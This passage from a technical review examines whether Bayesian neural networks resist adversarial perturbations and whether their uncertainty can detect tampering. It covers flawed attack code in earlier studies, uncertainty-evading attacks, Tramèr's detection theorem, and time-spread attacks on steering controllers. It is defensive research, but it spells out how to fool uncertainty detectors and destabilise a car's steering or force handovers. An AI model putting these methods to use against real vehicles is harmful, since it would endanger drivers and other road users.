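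The study used a different ε for each of the three training methods, so it can show trends within a method but can't compare robustness between methods. It also used only FGSM. If the more accurate HMC networks had more extreme outputs, their gradients would have vanished more often, and this gradient masking could have produced the upward trend without any gain in robustness.

Bortolussi and colleagues later compared BNNs with ordinary networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units. They used 50 posterior samples per gradient and added the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack failed and the accuracy without an attack.

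| Data and ε | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | Ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | VI | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

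These are large advantages for HMC, and PGD now does more damage than FGSM, as expected. But the BNNs look much weaker than in 2020. Under PGD, VI on MNIST scores 50.8%, compared with 93.8% in 2020 at the same ε. HMC on Fashion-MNIST scores 63.9%, compared with 82.6% in 2020, even though ε is now only half as large. The comparison is rough because the networks have different numbers of layers, but differences this large suggest that the result depends heavily on the details of the network and the attack.

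The HMC network's robustness on MNIST also comes with a loss of seven points of clean accuracy. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Blaas and Roberts that may explain part of this. In that study, BNNs with a narrow prior were less sensitive to input changes but could not fit the data, while BNNs with a wide prior fit the data but were more sensitive. Some of the advantage in the table could therefore come from a smoother function rather than from averaging. Separating these two effects would require an ordinary network with a weight penalty strong enough to lower its clean accuracy to 91.4% as well.

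### What was wrong with the attack code

Feng and colleagues found three errors in the public code for the 2020 experiments, and each of them weakens the attack.

The code applied the softmax twice. A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Standard attack packages expect scores and apply the softmax themselves, but a BNN outputs averaged probabilities, so the package applies the softmax a second time. Suppose there are ten classes and the BNN gives the correct one a probability of 1. The second softmax turns this into $e/(e+9) = 0.23$. If the BNN puts all its probability on a wrong class, the second softmax still gives the correct class $1/(e+9) = 0.085$. This confines the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the proper loss starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so the loss surface the attack has to climb is much flatter.

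The scores were also so large that they caused numerical errors. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 200, the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about $10^{-87}$. That is too small for single precision, so the computer stores zero and the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. This would explain why accuracy under attack was so close to the clean accuracy of about 95%, and why random changes, which always move every pixel by the full ε, lowered accuracy more. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for perturbations, which cuts a lead of 200 to 2. They then tested the perturbed images on the original, unscaled network.

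The remaining error is that the code attacked the average loss instead of the loss of the average. If member $i$ of $n$ sampled networks gives the correct class probability $p_i$, the two quantities are

$$\underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p_i}_{\text{average loss}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i\Big)}_{\text{loss of the average}}$$

An attack on a BNN with three members might leave them assigning probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001 to the correct class. The third member is completely fooled, but the average is 0.6, so with two classes the BNN still gives the right answer. To change that answer, the attack must push one of the first two members from 0.9 to just below 0.6. Attacking the third member further is useless because its probability is already almost zero.

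The slope of the average loss with respect to $p_i$ is $-1/(3p_i)$, which is about −0.37 for each of the first two members and about −333,000 for the third. The third member, which is already fooled, therefore gets more than 99.999% of the weight. The loss of the average has the same slope, −0.56, for all three. Part of the imbalance cancels in practice, because a probability near zero barely responds to changes in the image. If the log-odds of all three members respond equally strongly, the third member still gets 83% of the weight under the average loss, but less than 0.001% under the loss of the average.

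A steering network has no softmax, so the first two errors cannot arise there, but this one can. With squared error, the average loss equals the squared error of the mean angle plus the variance of the angles. An attack on the average loss can therefore raise it just by making the networks disagree. If two networks steer 0.3 too far left and two steer 0.3 too far right, the average loss is 0.09 even though the mean angle is correct.

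### The corrected attack and the size of ε

With these errors fixed and PGD extended to 40 steps, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.9% on clean images to 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD. The VI network's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 51.5% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

Feng and colleagues print these figures beside the 2020 ones, but their new attack used ε = 0.3, according to their appendix, while Carbone and colleagues used 0.1. Ordinary networks also fail almost completely at 0.3. The drop from 97% to 2% therefore combines the effects of the corrections, the extra steps and a perturbation three times as large, so we cannot infer from it how the 2020 networks would have fared against a correct attack at 0.1.

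The same paper also re-evaluated a training penalty proposed in 2021 to make BNNs more robust. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, had used attack code that computed each gradient from a single randomly chosen network, applied the softmax twice, and used a PGD step thousands of times larger than any sensible ε. Correcting these errors reduced accuracy on MNIST from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD. Both evaluations used ε = 0.3, so the corrections alone account for the change, although the original PGD result was already poor.

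On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy for HMC under PGD. Feng and colleagues trained their own HMC network and measured 6.7% at the same ε. Their network was convolutional and the earlier one was fully connected, so the architecture may account for some of the difference. It is unlikely to account for all 76 points, particularly as ordinary convolutional networks did no worse than the Bayesian one.

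### Tests on newly trained networks

In those tests Feng and colleagues compared ordinary networks with BNNs trained with HMC, VI, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space VI. Function-space VI is a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker knew the whole model. At each of 40 PGD steps, the attacker drew 10 posterior samples and changed the image to increase the loss of their average prediction. The final prediction was the average over 100 samples. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under PGD.

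| Data and ε | Network | HMC | VI | Dropout | Function-space VI | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional | 6.73 | 5.50 | 5.37 | 5.45 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | not run | 5.25 | 4.23 | 5.18 | 4.74 |

Results were less consistent under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, function-space VI kept 43.9% accuracy, against 24.0% for the ordinary network, but this advantage nearly disappeared under PGD. On MNIST, the ordinary convolutional network did better than HMC, with 37.2% against 21.4%. A study that used only FGSM could have found Bayesian networks either more or less robust than ordinary ones, depending on the data set and the training method.

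All of the models in the table score close to zero, so it cannot show whether one is somewhat more robust than another. To address this, Feng and colleagues lower ε in steps in an appendix and vary the prior, the learning rate, the weight penalty and the length of training. At small ε, robust accuracy depended strongly on these settings and on the random seed, which casts doubt on any comparison at small ε that uses one network of each kind. They plotted the range for each method and found no marked advantage for BNNs. This is better evidence against the claim than the near-zero scores are, because the weaker attacks left room for an advantage to appear.

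The HMC result is also limited because the 100 sampled networks may be too alike for averaging to cancel much. The run described in the appendix took these samples after a warm-up of another 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. If each weight starts with a velocity of about 1, it moves by only about 0.02 from one sample to the next. The experiment shows that HMC with a practical amount of computation gives no protection to a network of about 100,000 weights. It is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, and Feng and colleagues leave open what would happen with larger networks.

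They also do not dispute the theorem about infinitely wide networks. They criticize only the experiments, and remark that the theorem does not seem to explain how real networks behave. The two findings are compatible because the theorem does not cover finite perturbations or finite networks.

The journal article by Bortolussi and colleagues came out in 2025, but the journal accepted it in March 2024, before Feng and colleagues released their re-evaluation, so it is not a reply. The re-evaluation did not directly test the journal article's main results either. The figures that Feng and colleagues list as "reported" come from the 2020 paper, and the journal article links to a different code repository. However, the attack described in the journal article still averages the gradients of the separate losses. The 86.4% for HMC on MNIST was therefore measured against a weakened attack, and nobody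 can say how much of it would remain without running the proper attack on the same network at ε = 0.1.

### Seven recommendations

From these failures Feng and colleagues drew up advice for anyone who tests a BNN:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a random model, this means attacking the loss of the average prediction and not the average loss.
2. Make sure that the code applies the softmax only once.
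3. Fix the normalisation layers during the test, so that they do not adapt to the batch of images, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
4. Watch the gradients throughout the attack. They should not vanish.
5. Raise ε to see whether the model breaks, and if it does, check for masked gradients. If it does not, attack a single network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
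6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack, a standard collection.
7. Fit the attack to everything the system does with its output. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should target the uncertainty too.

The fifth item deserves wider use because it requires no knowledge of the code. With a large enough ε, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. If accuracy stays high as ε approaches this point, the attack must be faulty.

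### Does an attack without gradients settle the matter?

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the model's gradient from how the output changes when the input is changed slightly, instead of computing it directly. They chose it because earlier work had found it effective on networks whose gradients vanish or are misleading. ZOO did substantially less damage to BNNs than to ordinary networks on both data sets, and less to HMC networks than to VI networks. If masked gradients fully explained the BNNs' success, ZOO should have been more effective against them.

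That is the strongest remaining evidence for robustness, but it has several weaknesses. One is that overflow can make ZOO fail too. If the correct class's score leads by 200 before a small change and by 199.9 after it, the stored probabilities are identical and the estimated slope is zero. The attack would then fail for the same reason as FGSM, unless it uses the scores directly or the experimenter rescales them.

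Sampling can also interfere with ZOO's slope estimates. If each query draws new networks from the posterior, the output varies a little even when the image stays the same. If the output varies by 0.001 and ZOO changes a pixel by 0.001, the noise alone produces an apparent slope of about 1, which can hide the real one. Holding the sampled networks fixed, or averaging many queries, removes the problem.

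The comparison also reuses the attack settings from the study of 1,000 networks, in which ε differed between training methods, so it does not measure the difference at equal attack strength. If the more robust networks faced the larger ε, the results understate their advantage.

A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so the ZOO result cannot offset the failures that Feng and colleagues found. The networks in the journal article may still be more robust than ordinary ones at the smaller ε used there. Feng and colleagues did not run ZOO or any other gradient-free attack because PGD had already broken every network they trained.

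### Earlier and later studies

The largest robustness gains in the earlier literature come from testing BNNs with attacks computed against a different model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used German traffic signs in 43 classes and satellite images with and without aircraft. It compared an ordinary convolutional network with several BNNs of the same design, trained by forms of VI. At ε = 0.1, PGD cut the ordinary network's accuracy on traffic signs to 2.4%, while a fully Bayesian network's accuracy was 77.9%. But the perturbations were computed against the ordinary network, and the same images were then shown to the BNNs. The paper calls these attacks "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model, but this was true only for the ordinary network.

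Pang and colleagues did not test a second ordinary network with different starting weights, which might have resisted the transferred images just as well. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of a posterior from the effect of using a different network. The transferred images still reduced the same fully Bayesian design's accuracy to 24.5% on the satellite images, although there were only two classes. On traffic signs, a version with uncertainty only in the final classifying layers reached 75.6% accuracy, almost as high as with uncertainty throughout. Pang and colleagues read this as a reason to save computation. It also fits the simpler explanation that almost any change of weights makes a perturbation designed for another network less effective.

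Results like these matter for a car whose maker keeps its network secret, because an attacker might have to prepare perturbations on a substitute network. They give no assurance if the attacker has the network or can query it.

Feng and colleagues mention two further studies from 2021. Uchendu and colleagues reported marginal improvements from VI in two standard image architectures, but did not release code that would let others check the attack. Blaas found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues describe this as the first negative evidence in the literature, so the doubt predates their re-evaluation.

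Later work has not restored the strong claim. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compared an ordinary convolutional network with a BNN, an ensemble and a random-set network, which assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Under FGSM on MNIST, the BNN was more accurate at small ε, but its accuracy dropped sharply as ε grew. On CIFAR-10, the random-set network was the most robust. The PGD test used ten steps of 1/255, so no pixel could move more than 0.039 from its starting value, which is small by the usual standards for MNIST.

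*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) developed attacks on either the model's point prediction or its whole predictive distribution. The attacks need only samples from the model's predictions. They work for regression as well as classification, which makes them more relevant to controllers, whose outputs are usually continuous. Small perturbations exposed serious weaknesses in BNNs trained by VI. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also starts from BNNs trained by VI, but defends them by training on attacked inputs, sometimes mixed half and half with clean ones, rather than relying on the posterior for protection.

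### Bayesian inference or mere randomness

A BNN that samples new weights for each prediction is random, and this randomness can affect an attack whether or not the model is Bayesian. Most simply, it can mislead an attacker who computes each gradient from one random draw. Liu and colleagues combined a BNN with adversarial training in 2018 and reported better robustness. According to Feng and colleagues, Zimmermann showed a year later that much of the gain disappeared when the attack averaged its gradients over several draws. The remaining gain may have come from the adversarial training.

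Randomness during training can also change the network itself. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a posterior. The researchers took a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, added Gaussian noise to the output of its second layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. In the most successful version, the noise was largest in the directions an attack had moved that layer's output. A classifier trained with such noise should learn to keep its decision boundary further away in those directions.

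At ε = 0.16, accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, was 33% with this shaped noise, 4% with noise of equal size in every direction and 0% without noise. Under Square, an attack that searches at random and uses no gradients, the figures were 75%, 59% and 6%. AutoPGD did more damage than Square, so the gradients must have been of some use. The noise may still have weakened both attacks. The paper's methods section does not mention averaging gradients over noise draws, and Square has to compare outputs that vary at random. The true robust accuracy could therefore be lower than 33%.

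Preble and colleagues got similar results when they took the noise's shape from images with ordinary Gaussian noise, so the benefit of shaped noise does not seem to depend on information about the attack. At ε = 0.18, this version did slightly better against AutoPGD, with 33% accuracy compared with 25%. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gave more protection than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57%.

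These experiments provide little evidence that Bayesian inference itself makes networks robust. Preble and colleagues improved robustness with noise that does not represent uncertainty about the weights, though a more careful attack might reduce the gain. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, BNNs with no other defence did no better than ordinary networks. Randomness alone is not enough either, since dropout also failed and noise of equal size in every direction helped very little against a strong attack. To show that the posterior itself improves robustness, an experiment would have to compare it with random weights of the same overall spread, at equal clean accuracy, and attack the averaged prediction of both.

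## Can a model's uncertainty reveal that its input has been tampered with?

The attacks described so far aimed only to make the averaged prediction wrong. A wrong prediction does less harm if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold and the controller brakes or hands over to a person instead of acting on the prediction. This defence works against an attacker only if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold for every harmful perturbation within ε and stays below it on nearly all ordinary inputs.

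### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration error is averaged over naturally occurring inputs, so a model can have a low average error and still be confidently wrong on a small set of inputs. Suppose a set of images with a probability of 0.1% has a member within ε of every ordinary image, and the model is always wrong on this set with 90% confidence. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 there, so the set adds at most 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to the average calibration error. Yet an attacker can move any ordinary image into the set and fool the model every time, without triggering an alarm that flags low confidence.

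Such a set can be simple. Suppose images have 3,072 pixels that vary independently, each with a Gaussian distribution, and the bad set is the brightest 0.1% of images. Raising every pixel by 0.12 standard deviations moves more than 99.9% of all images into the bad set. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so this figure does not apply to them, but small changes to many pixels still add up, as they did in the weighted-sum example.

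### Which kind of uncertainty to watch

For a classifier, the natural measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. If $T$ sampled networks give the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the entropy $H$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

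The epistemic part $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Suppose a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. If every network assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If half the networks assign 100% to 1 and the other half assign 100% to 7, both quantities are 1 bit.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that a detector should use mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. The networks should disagree about adversarial images if those images lie off the data manifold, where training does not constrain their predictions. Entropy also rises there, but it causes false alarms because it also rises on ambiguous images that have not been tampered with.

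They also pointed out that an attack that makes a wrong class more probable lowers the entropy as a side effect, and that mutual information can never exceed entropy. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. An attacker who only wants a confident wrong answer can therefore evade detection by both measures without knowing that they are in use.

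### The early detectors and how they failed

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined the variance of a dropout network's predictions over 50 runs with an estimate of how densely training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer. Their detector reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. They trained the detector on examples of the same attacks they used to test it.

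Their results already showed that uncertainty alone could miss an attack. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of the images. When the attack continued for many more steps, it raised the uncertainty of only 4.0%. The extra steps had presumably moved the images deep into the wrong class, where the dropout networks' predictions agreed again. The density estimate fell for 98.8% of these images, which probably explains why the combined detector still worked.

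Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors and tested Feinman's two signals separately. The density signal failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, because 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals. Dropout uncertainty did far better, catching 75% of attacks that made no attempt to evade it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

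Their first attempt to fool the classifier and the dropout detector together also failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced this to the uncertainty score, which varied over too wide a range for the gradient search to balance against the other goals. So they left uncertainty out of the objective and searched for an image that several randomly drawn dropout networks all put in the same wrong class. Agreement among the networks makes the variance low, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

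The attack did need larger perturbations. On MNIST, their average straight-line size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can see. On CIFAR-10, it rose fivefold to 1.1, or about 0.02 of the brightness range per pixel if spread evenly, but the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. An attacker with a tight limit on ε might well fail against it. Keeping the network secret would add little protection, though, since 90% of the MNIST images Carlini and Wagner prepared on one network also fooled another trained on different data.

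Smith and Gal then reported that mutual information could detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that, besides an attack weakened by a double softmax, it contained two errors that flattered the detector:

- The normalisation layers went on adapting to each batch during the test. Clean, attacked and noisy images went through separately, so the network could pick up differences between whole batches.
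- The noisy images were there to check that the detector accepts harmless noise. Their pixels ran from 0 to 255, but the code cut every value down to between 0 and 1, which left the images almost identical. The network gave them very low uncertainty, and this improved the detector's score.

With the errors corrected, rejecting the most uncertain images did not make the remaining predictions more accurate, and mutual information did no better than entropy.

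According to Feng and colleagues, the first successful attack on Bayesian detection was against GP classifiers, where Grosse and colleagues (2018) manipulated both the prediction and the uncertainty. Detection can therefore fail even without a dropout network's crude approximation to a posterior. The GP with a Gaussian kernel, discussed earlier, suggests how such an attack is possible. Its standard deviation rises as an image moves away from the training data, but it need not rise much if the attacker can move the image towards training images of another class.

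### Accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain images

To test newer methods, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejected them in order of entropy, starting with the most uncertain. They measured accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. The mean of these accuracies is the average selective accuracy.

Suppose that half of the images are attacked, and that the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50%. An ideal detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy rises to 100% by the time half of the images are gone. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, and accuracy falls to zero. After the ideal detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$. Averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy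 is therefore 84.7% for the ideal detector and 15.3% for the worst. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats the rise and fall as straight lines.

The two attacks were ordinary PGD, which targets only the label, and a two-stage version called PGD+. PGD+ runs PGD for 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the model's uncertainty, all within ε of the original image. The table gives the average selective accuracy in percent.

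| Data and ε | Attack | HMC | VI | Dropout | Function-space VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 63.2 | 35.3 | 24.6 | 38.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD+ | 60.2 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 47.7 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | PGD+ | 41.3 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | not run | 19.8 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD+ | not run | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |

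All of the methods that need less compute scored far below 50%, which is worse than chance. The networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, so a car that stopped when uncertainty was high would tend to stop for clean images and keep driving on attacked ones. Ordinary PGD was enough to cause this, as expected from Smith and Gal's argument about entropy. Under FGSM, every method scored between 62% and 89%, partly because FGSM changed fewer labels. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have made the detectors look useful.

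HMC is the exception. On MNIST it kept 60.2% under PGD+, about 30% of the way from random to ideal. On Fashion-MNIST it fell below random but still beat the methods that need less compute by at least 12 points. This is the best evidence that a more faithful posterior gives a better warning of tampering.

This is not strong evidence, though. According to the appendix, the HMC network was trained on only 10,000 images to save memory. If the other networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, some of HMC's extra uncertainty may come from having less data. Feng and colleagues also did not tune their attacks to do the most damage possible, so a stronger attack might push the 60% lower.

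### How a perturbation can keep the networks in agreement

The prediction and the uncertainty are hard to separate. Both are functions of the same pixels, and an attacker can follow the gradient of either. Suppose a steering controller averages five networks whose gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Averaging shrinks the gradient to about 45% of a single network's, as before, so shifting the mean steering angle by $\Delta$ takes a perturbation 2.2 times as large.

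The shortest perturbation that achieves this follows the sum of the gradients and shifts every network's angle by exactly $\Delta$, so the variance of the angles does not change. In this case averaging means the attack needs a larger perturbation, but the alarm adds no further protection, because the best attack on the mean already goes undetected.

If the gradients differ in length, the same attack shifts some networks' outputs further than others and their disagreement grows. The attacker can prevent this by choosing a perturbation that shifts every output by $\Delta$. For five networks, this gives five equations in 3,072 unknown pixel changes, which have a solution unless one gradient is a linear combination of the others. Real networks are not linear, so the attacker must take small steps. Making the shifts equal can also require a larger perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner found. The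 alarm's value therefore depends on whether that larger perturbation still fits within ε.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are equivalent problems up to a factor of two in ε, if computing time does not matter. Many researchers had regarded detection as easier, since a detector does not have to recover the right answer.

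His definition of a robust detector has two parts. It must classify the clean image $x$ correctly, and for every image within ε of $x$ it must give either the correct label or a rejection. From any such detector one can build a classifier that resists perturbations of size ε/2. Given a perturbed image $\hat x$ within ε/2 of $x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
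2. If not, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, so its label must be correct.

The search, however, is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network, so the proof does not yield a classifier that anyone could run. The proof also leaves open the possibility that a problem has a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle to robust classification is a shortage of data, not of computing time, and his construction needs no extra data. A surprising claim about detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification.

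A detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of the 14 completely.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that resists perturbations of size ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. The option to reject can therefore double the perturbation that a system withstands. However, accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, so a detector built from the 79% classifier would reject or mislabel about 21% of clean images.

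Tramèr's proof concerns labels, but its first construction also works for continuous actions. If a steering angle counts as correct when it is within a fixed tolerance of the right angle for $x$, every step still holds. A designer who expects an uncertainty alarm to protect a fragile steering network is therefore relying on something close to a robust steering network.

### Testing several inputs together

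A detector that looks at a batch of inputs has more information than one that looks at a single input, and Tramèr's result does not directly limit it because that result concerns single inputs. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. One of their statistics measures how widely the batch spreads out in the features of an ordinary classifier, and the other measures how those features respond to added Gaussian noise. They call both "uncertainty", but neither comes from a posterior over weights.

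The test shuffles the two sets together many times to find how large a difference chance would produce, then sets the threshold so that at most 5% of clean batches raise an alarm. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, it caught every batch of ten images attacked by PGD. Zhou and colleagues then wrote an attack that also minimises the detector's statistic. Against this attack, detection using the measure of spread alone fell from 100% to 18.6%. The combined test still caught 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty.

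This result is much better than those of the dropout and VI detectors, but the same people designed the detector and the attack. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on dropout also failed, and succeeded only after they changed the objective. An attacker can also evade the test by mixing perturbed images with clean ones. When only 20% of the images in a batch of 50 came from ordinary PGD, the test raised an alarm 35% of the time.

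The test would have further problems in a car. The 5% limit assumes that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set. Ten successive frames of one road look far more alike than ten frames from a varied collection, so a test that is sensitive to spread may flag them even when they are clean. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts can set off the alarm. An attack that needs only one or two frames would also be over before the test had a full batch to check.

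### False alarms and forced handovers

Even a low false-alarm rate per image produces many false alarms when a car's controller reads 30 frames a second. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of simple attacks with a false-alarm rate just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, the car would get 18 false alarms a minute. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. A batch test at the 5% significance level, run on each successive group of ten frames, would give nine false alarms a minute even if its assumptions held.

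To reduce false alarms, the designer can raise the uncertainty threshold, though the system will then miss more attacks, or have the system respond only when uncertainty stays high for several frames. Waiting for several frames removes isolated false alarms but delays the response. It does not help much with glare or an unusual lorry, which can keep uncertainty high for seconds.

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), whose work Feng and colleagues summarise, devised an attack that raises a network's uncertainty on images it classifies correctly and lowers it on those it misclassifies, without changing the predicted labels. They applied it to ordinary networks and to Monte Carlo dropout. A test of robust accuracy would show no damage, but an uncertainty-based detector would reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones.

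The attack needs the true label because the label determines whether to raise or lower the uncertainty. An attacker who only wants to stop a car doesn't need the label, because raising the uncertainty on every frame is enough if the controller steers well on most frames. Stopping the car is likely to be easier than making it steer badly unnoticed, since the attacker does not have to choose a wrong action or keep the networks in agreement.

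Under Tramèr's definition of robustness, a detector that accepts every clean image and rejects every perturbed one is perfectly robust. In a car, however, that detector would let anyone who can alter the camera image force a handover to the driver at any moment, even in fast traffic when the driver is not paying attention. To prevent this, the controller would have to keep steering correctly on the altered frames, which is the problem the detector was supposed to avoid.

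## What do experiments with uncertainty-aware policies show?

Researchers have tested Bayesian networks that steer real and simulated cars in new weather, past obstacles missing from the training data, and with faulty sensors. Any gains in safety came from braking, handing over control or switching to another sensor, not from averaging. None of these experiments includes an attacker who searches for the most harmful change to the input, although such attacks can do a lot of damage to ordinary policies.

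### An attack spread over time

Because each steering error changes the next image, an attacker can choose a false reading for what it will lead to later.

Suppose a car steers back towards the centre of its lane in proportion to its measured offset. It overshoots a little, and each swing to the left is about half as wide as the one before. A constant error of 0.1 metres in the reading shifts the car by only 0.1 metres. But if the error varies smoothly between −0.1 and +0.1 metres in time with the car's own swing, the swing grows to about 0.5 metres on either side, even though the reading is never off by more than 0.1 metres. An attacker who looks only for the largest immediate steering error in each frame has no reason to time the errors this way.

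Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined this kind of attack formally. They start from a Markov decision process, which describes a system by its states $s$, the actions $a$ open to the controller, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state and a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an adversary and, for every state, a set $B(s)$ of false readings that the adversary may use. Each step then runs as follows:

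1. The system is in its true state $s$.
2. The adversary picks a false reading $\hat s$ from $B(s)$.
3. The policy sees only $\hat s$ and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$.
4. The system moves to a new state from the true state $s$, not from $\hat s$.

A false GPS position, for example, only changes what the controller does, and the car then responds from its actual position.

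For a fixed policy, the lowest total reward that an adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Because of the last term, the adversary gives up some immediate damage if that leads to a state $s'$ from which it can do more. For a system with few states, one can apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they converge to the true worst case.

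They also prove that a policy may need to be random to do well under attack. In a three-state example, the best policy for the undisturbed system gets no reward under attack, because the adversary can always report a state for which the policy picks the wrong action. A policy that picks its actions at random still gets some reward. A BNN that draws new weights for each decision also acts at random, whereas one that averages many networks is nearly deterministic. The example supports randomising actions, but it doesn't show that the randomness should come from a posterior.

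Another of their theorems limits the reward that an adversary can take away. Let $D$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities (the total variation distance) that any permitted false reading causes in any state. Then the loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, ignoring its sign, for a single step. If averaging made the policy less sensitive to false readings, $D$ would shrink and so would the bound. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while no loss can exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound therefore says nothing unless false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 1% in every state. The factor is this large because the theorem allows for small errors that build up over many steps.

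### Learned adversaries

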